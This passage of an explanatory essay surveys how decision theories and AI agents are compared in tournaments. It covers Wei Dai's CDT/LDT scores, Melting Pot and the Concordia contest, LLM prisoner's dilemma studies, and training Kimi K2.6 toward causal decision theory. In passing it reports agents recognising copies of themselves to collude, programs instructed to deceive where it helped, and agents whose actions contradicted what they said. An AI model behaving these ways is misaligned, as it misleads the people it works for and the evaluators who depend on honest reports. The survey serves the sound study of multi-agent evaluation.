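*Decision Theory Anti-realism* makes a similar argument by listing eight things that "better decision theory" might mean. One can ask which act would pay more if a miracle overrode the player's programming at the moment of choice. In Newcomb's problem, that favours taking both boxes, since the forecast no longer has to be right. One can instead ask which players actually end up richer, and that favours one-boxers. One can also ask which theory pays those who adopt it, which program pays its owner, or which beliefs about decision theory lead programmers to write profitable programs. The answers can all differ, because a predictor could reward or punish players at any of these levels. The essay concludes that nothing remains to argue about once the question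 is precise. A reader objected that people before modern chemistry might have said the same about theories of matter, and that better concepts may still turn up. They may, but that possibility doesn't give us a measure to use in the meantime.

Some claims about what would have happened can be checked, though. Suppose a "genetic decision theory" told people to choose as if they were also choosing for their identical twin. This theory implies that cooperating with a twin always earns 2 and defecting always earns 1. If twins often choose differently, its followers will sometimes cooperate and get nothing, and their results will contradict the theory. Which choices go together is partly a matter of fact, so a theory can be wrong about it. But such a check can't settle Wei Dai's case, because the CDT and LDT players there agree about what all 100 players will do.

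Tournaments avoid part of the difficulty because they record what players earned and need no account of what would have happened. Nobody disputes the 297 points, or the 9,910 in Topper's second game. But a tournament with selection compares whole theories, and two-boxers can accept its averages while denying that those averages determine which act is rational.

The organiser also has to decide what to vary. In Wei Dai's tournament, four reasonable choices give these scores:

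| What the organiser compares | CDT player | LDT player |
|---|---|---|
| One place among 99 LDT players who can't identify types | 297 | 198 |
| One place among 99 LDT players who can | 99 | 198 |
| One place among 99 CDT players | 99 | 99 |
| All 100 places at once | 99 | 198 |

All four satisfy Greene's condition, at least if players use each other's types only to predict choices. The first is the right test for someone joining an established population of LDT players unnoticed, and the last is right for someone choosing a theory for everybody. The organiser must weight the first two to combine them, as with any set of games. If a lone CDT player goes unidentified in a share m of its games, it averages 1 + 2m points a game. An LDT player in the same place averages 2, so the CDT player scores higher only if it goes unidentified in more than half of its games.

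## How are AI agents tested among unfamiliar players?

Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) argue in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* that developers should test agents with players the agents never met in training. They give the example of self-driving cars, which may be a small minority among human drivers and rival makes, or may become the majority. Unlike the organiser of a contest between decision theories, a company that sells these cars cannot specify who else will be on the road.

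### Held-out partners

Melting Pot, a set of tests from the AI company DeepMind, separates a game's world and rules from the players in it. The agents under test first train together in that world. Testers then put them among a background population of bots they have never met. The agents can react to the bots but can't retrain. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) stresses that the agents already know the environment, so the tests isolate the effect of unfamiliar players.

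The 2021 version had 21 games for two to sixteen players and about 85 test scenarios. The tested agents outnumber the bots in "resident" scenarios and are outnumbered by them in "visitor" scenarios. A third kind of scenario, with copies of one agent in every place, is used to test what would happen if everyone behaved like that agent. The main score is the average return of the tested agents only.

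The stag hunt from the start shows what this adds to self-play, in which agents meet only the players they trained with. Suppose that eight players each meet all the others once, that a joint stag is worth 6 to each hunter, and that a hare is worth 2. The average payoffs per meeting are:

| Tested agents | Self-play | Six agents, two hare-hunting bots | One agent, seven hare-hunting bots |
|---|---|---|---|
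| Always hunt stag | 6 | 4.3 | 0 |
| Always hunt hare | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The stag hunters look three times as good in self-play. Averaging the resident and visitor scenarios narrows their lead to 2.14 to 2, and adding a second visitor scenario like the first would put them behind. The number of scenarios of each kind therefore determines how much weight each population mix gets in the average.

Leibo and colleagues found this pattern in their own stag hunt. They trained some agents to maximize the group's average reward and others to maximize their own. Two of the three types of group-minded agent did about as well in self-play as their selfish counterparts, but scored closer to random play in the tests. They had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. Group-minded agents also did worse overall, although they were the only ones that learned to do much better than random in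 a game about keeping a shared river clean. The test with copies revealed a different weakness in a game about chemical reactions. One group did well in self-play because its members had specialised, but copies of a single specialist did badly.

The ranking also depends on whose payoffs count. The bots earned more on average when they played with group-minded agents. If the bots represent the public, their payoffs may matter more than those of the tested agents.

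### The Concordia contest

Concordia applies the same design to language models, in scenarios written in ordinary prose. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2024 contest in which 25 teams submitted final entries. Every team had to use the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and competed on the code around it, such as the agent's memory and the questions it put to the model. A part of the simulation called the Game Master determined the consequences of each action.

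The agents played in five settings: friends choosing a pub, merchants haggling over fruit, workers deciding whether to strike, villages negotiating an alliance against raiders, and reality-show contestants playing games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Teams developed their agents on public scenarios. The organisers then tested the agents as residents and visitors in 14 new scenarios, with background players the teams hadn't seen. Most of these scenarios rewarded agents for finding a mutual gain, but a few included uncooperative players.

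The average agent scored 0.43, where 0 is the lowest possible score and 1 is the highest. Only five entries did significantly better than a simple "rational agent" that the organisers supplied for comparison. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation or following a convention. Two entries tried to recognise copies of themselves, as the cliques in earlier tournaments did, and finished 20th and 23rd out of 26.

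The top five then played each other and the rational agent in a final. Their Elo ratings were:

| Entry | New scenarios | Final |
|---|---|---|
| MegaMind | 1588 | 1433 |
| Fluffyagent | 1577 | 1538 |
| Super agent | 1566 | 1476 |
| Cgcal | 1564 | 1561 |
| Loss aversion agent | 1562 | 1533 |
| Rational agent | 1477 | 1459 |

Cgcal, which looked for common ground with other players while considering its own expected profit, rose from fourth to first. MegaMind, which switched between "expert" personalities to counter its opponents, fell from first to last. Some reshuffling is unsurprising because the first-round ratings were nearly tied, and a 24-point Elo lead means only a 53% chance of winning. MegaMind's fall below the rational agent is more striking, although three voting methods ranked MegaMind fourth, ahead of that agent.

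Several teams reported that their agents scored much higher on the public scenarios than on the new ones. Smith and colleagues suspect that these agents were overfitted, meaning that their designers had tuned them too closely to the public scenarios. Contestants also complained that the organisers changed the evaluation model partway through, which could explain some of the drop. The scores are little guide to how current models would perform, since those are far more capable than Gemma 2. The change in the agents' ranking in the final is a more lasting result, because it came from a change of partners.

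### Models that choose each move

Tests of newer models have mostly used simpler games. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) mixes models including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna in a collective-risk dilemma, in which players who contribute too little to a common fund risk losing what they kept. The models cooperated but did not adapt. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tests nine frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, against fixed strategies in 38 games. Its main finding is that models from different companies and generations compete in similar ways but differ in how they cooperate. It ran each combination of frontier model, game and opponent only once, and the frontier models never played each other.

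Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, added selection. Their repeated prisoner's dilemma started with two copies each of ten classic strategies, a Google model and an OpenAI model, 24 players in all. Before every move, a model received the rules, the history of the match and the chance that the match would end after that move. It then gave a reason and a choice. After each of five phases, a type's numbers changed in proportion to the square of its score relative to the average. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, the results were:

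| Chance of ending after each move | Gemini cooperated | GPT cooperated | Gemini players at the end | GPT players at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% | 2 | 3 |
| 25% | 77% | 87% | 2 | 2 |
| 75% | 2% | 96% | 16 | 0 |

In the shortest matches, a player facing tit for tat can expect 4 points from cooperating and 5.3 from always defecting, so Gemini was right to switch to defection and GPT lost points by continuing to cooperate. Yet their average scores over the whole tournament were almost the same, at 2.21 and 2.17 points a move. This is probably because GPT played only in the first two phases, when some players still cooperated, while Gemini's average includes later phases in which nearly everyone defected. The final population was 16 Gemini players and eight copies of a tit for tat variant that opens with a defection. These players would have earned about 1 point a move from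 each other, so the strategy that helped Gemini spread also left its final population with low scores.

At 25%, no type gained or lost members, which Payne and Alloui-Cros call an equilibrium "sweet spot". Rounding is a simpler explanation. A type with two members gains a third only if its score is about 12% above average, and loses one only if it is about 13% below, so moderate differences in score would not have changed the numbers. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each of these tournaments only once.

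A separate tournament with three language models, a program that infers its opponent's strategy, and a random player shows how much a model's behavior depends on its opponents. After being exploited, GPT-4o mini cooperated on the next move 47% of the time, compared with 16% when it played among the classic strategies in matches of the same length. Claude 3 Haiku did so 63% of the time and Gemini 9%. Claude still finished with five players to GPT's three, and Gemini finished with six.

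### Models that write strategies

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked models for complete strategies instead. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral plans for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and GPT-4o turned them into code. Populations of 12 players then competed in matches of 1,000 moves. A player's chance of being copied depended on its total payoff, and the copy replaced a player chosen at random until only one attitude remained. The table shows how often the aggressive players took over:

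| Author and prompt | 4 of 12 aggressive at the start | Same, with noise | 8 of 12 aggressive at the start | Same, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
| GPT-4o, after criticising its own plan | 19% | 28% | 49% | 63% |
| Claude, plain prompt | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude, after criticising its own plan | 16% | 37% | 50% | 60% |

If attitude made no difference, the aggressive players would take over the population 33% of the time from the smaller start and 67% from the larger. They usually did worse than that. GPT-4o's 66% is almost exactly the 67% expected from the larger start, which its payoffs explain. Against an aggressive strategy, its aggressive strategies averaged 1.81 points a move and its cooperative ones 1.55. Against a cooperative strategy, the aggressive ones averaged 2.09 and the cooperative ones 3.00, which makes this another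 stag hunt. With eight aggressive players out of 12, all three attitudes average 1.94, so selection favours none of them at the start.

Noise, which reversed 10% of moves, usually helped the aggressive strategies. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise hides aggression, because an opponent can't tell an attack from a mistake. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) applies the same method to newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

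In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) let programs read each other's code, as in program equilibrium. Copies of one model, Kimi K2, wrote all the programs under different instructions. Some had to maximize their payoff, some had to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some could deceive where it helped. Each pair wrote programs for ten rounds of ten moves, and each copy saw its opponent's previous program before writing its next one.

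When the researchers put the average payoffs into the replicator dynamics for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both the honest type and the deceptive type were stable once common. In the Coin Game, where players move around a grid and can take coins that belong to the other, the plain payoff maximizers took over from every starting mix. The programs read their opponents' code most in the first round and later relied more on the history of play. The agents writing the programs still responded to their opponents' code in later rounds, when a language model acting as judge rated only about 10% of programs as unrelated to the opponent's last one.

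### What each method measures

Move-by-move tests record what a model does, including its lapses, but only in situations that come up. GPT-4o mini never defected first in the 75% tournament, so its record there doesn't show what it would do after getting away with a defection. A written strategy covers every situation. Researchers can read it before anyone uses it and replay it against new opponents without querying the model again.

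However, a model that writes a good strategy may not follow it when it makes each choice afresh. Concordia contestants reported mismatches between what their agents said and what they then did. The scores of written strategies also depend on the translation into code, which included some repairs by hand in Willis and colleagues' study. A direct comparison would have the same model both write a strategy and make each choice afresh against the same opponents. Neither Willis and colleagues nor Payne and Alloui-Cros tried this.

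### Testing a model's decision theory

An AI agent may also meet copies of itself, and then its decision theory can matter more than its skill at predicting what strangers will do. In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about Newcomb's problem and similar cases. Some have correct answers, such as what causal decision theory (CDT) recommends in a given problem. Another 130 ask for the model's own view, and researchers can score each answer as agreeing with evidential decision theory (EDT), CDT, both or neither.

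In 2026, researchers used these questions to test whether training could change a model's views. They trained Kimi K2.6 on one-shot prisoner's dilemmas against another instance of itself with the same prompt. In the basic version, each instance got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 2 points and the other lost 1. The prompts described situations such as two vendors setting prices, and avoided words like "prisoner" and "defect".

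For each prompt, the model made 16 attempts. The researchers scored each attempt by its average payoff against the other 15, then reinforced those that beat the group's average and discouraged the rest. Suppose that 12 attempts cooperate and four defect:

| | Average payoff | Compared with the group's average of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Each cooperating attempt | 0.47 | 0.28 below |
| Each defecting attempt | 1.60 | 0.85 above |

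Training therefore makes defection more common, even though the group's average falls to 0 once every attempt defects. It compares each choice with the alternative while holding the other attempts fixed, as CDT does. It also reinforces the reasoning that leads to defection along with the defection itself. Comparing the averages of whole groups would have favoured cooperation, because each cooperating attempt loses 1 point and gives its partner 2.

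After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory when asked which decision theory is correct. On the 130 questions about its views, 24 answers moved from evidential to causal decision theory and two moved the other way. Only three of those 24 concerned prisoner's dilemmas against copies, while seven involved a predictor and three were abstract, so the effect went beyond the game used in training. For comparison, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory in all 100 answers.

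This shows that such an effect is possible, but not how large it would be in ordinary training, where few tasks pit a model against an exact copy of itself. Defecting in these games is also an imperfect sign of CDT. Two instances of a model can answer differently because each samples its answer at random. A model that knew it cooperated in exactly 60% of attempts would learn nothing about its twin from its own choice, so it should defect under EDT too. The questions about the model's views avoid this problem, but they measure what a model endorses, which may differ from what it does.

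### Textbook games

Language models learn from text that includes decades of writing about the prisoner's dilemma. Willis and colleagues tried to hide the game in stories on topics such as trade talks, but the models still produced strategies from game theory. Kimi K2.6 also reliably recognised the disguised dilemmas it was given.

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that memory can't explain their results, because the literature contains no matches between language models and because the right strategy changed with the length of the match. This rules out reciting one famous strategy. But the principle that defection works better when a match is likely to end soon is in textbooks, so a model that had learned it there would also be expected to switch as Gemini did.

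Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested recognition more directly by giving models the code of 239 strategies and asking whether each would always cooperate for ten moves against a constant cooperator. The best model was right 88% of the time, and 84% of the time after they scrambled every name in the code. So the models were not relying on labels, though they may have recognised the logic of familiar strategies such as tit for tat, which scrambling names does not change. Their Coin Game, which produced a different winner, is a better check on whether results carry over because its strategies are less familiar.

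Familiarity with a game is harmless if the agent will face the same game after release. It becomes a problem when testers treat cooperation in a known puzzle as evidence of how the agent will act in a contract negotiation that nobody has labelled as a game. The wording of the prompt adds to the uncertainty. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports that instructions heavily influence how a model plays. In runs without noise that used the larger start, GPT-4o's aggressive strategies took over 35% of the time with Willis and colleagues' story prompts and 66% of the time with the plain prompt.

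### Partners chosen by the tester

Held-out partners are new to the agent, but the evaluators still choose them. Melting Pot specified how each bot should behave, trained it with rewards for that behaviour, and rejected bots that failed to show it. One bot, for example, cleans the river only when others do. A different set of bots could favour different agents, just as two extra programs determined who won Axelrod's first tournament. Most of Concordia's background players were designed to be open to cooperation, so an agent could do well there without learning much about handling hostile players.

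Concordia's final used other entrants as partners, which took some of this choice away from the designers. *Environment Duels* (2026) goes further by having models write the tests. Nine models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, each wrote ten environments, and every model then attempted all 90. This reduces the risk that one team's idea of a hard problem decides the ranking. However, the organisers still chose the nine models, and models trained on similar data may leave out the same kinds of problem.

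Testers can publish a separate score for each kind of partner and each population mix, as well as the average. A developer who expects mostly hostile strangers, or mostly copies of the same agent, can then reweight the scores to match without rerunning the tests.
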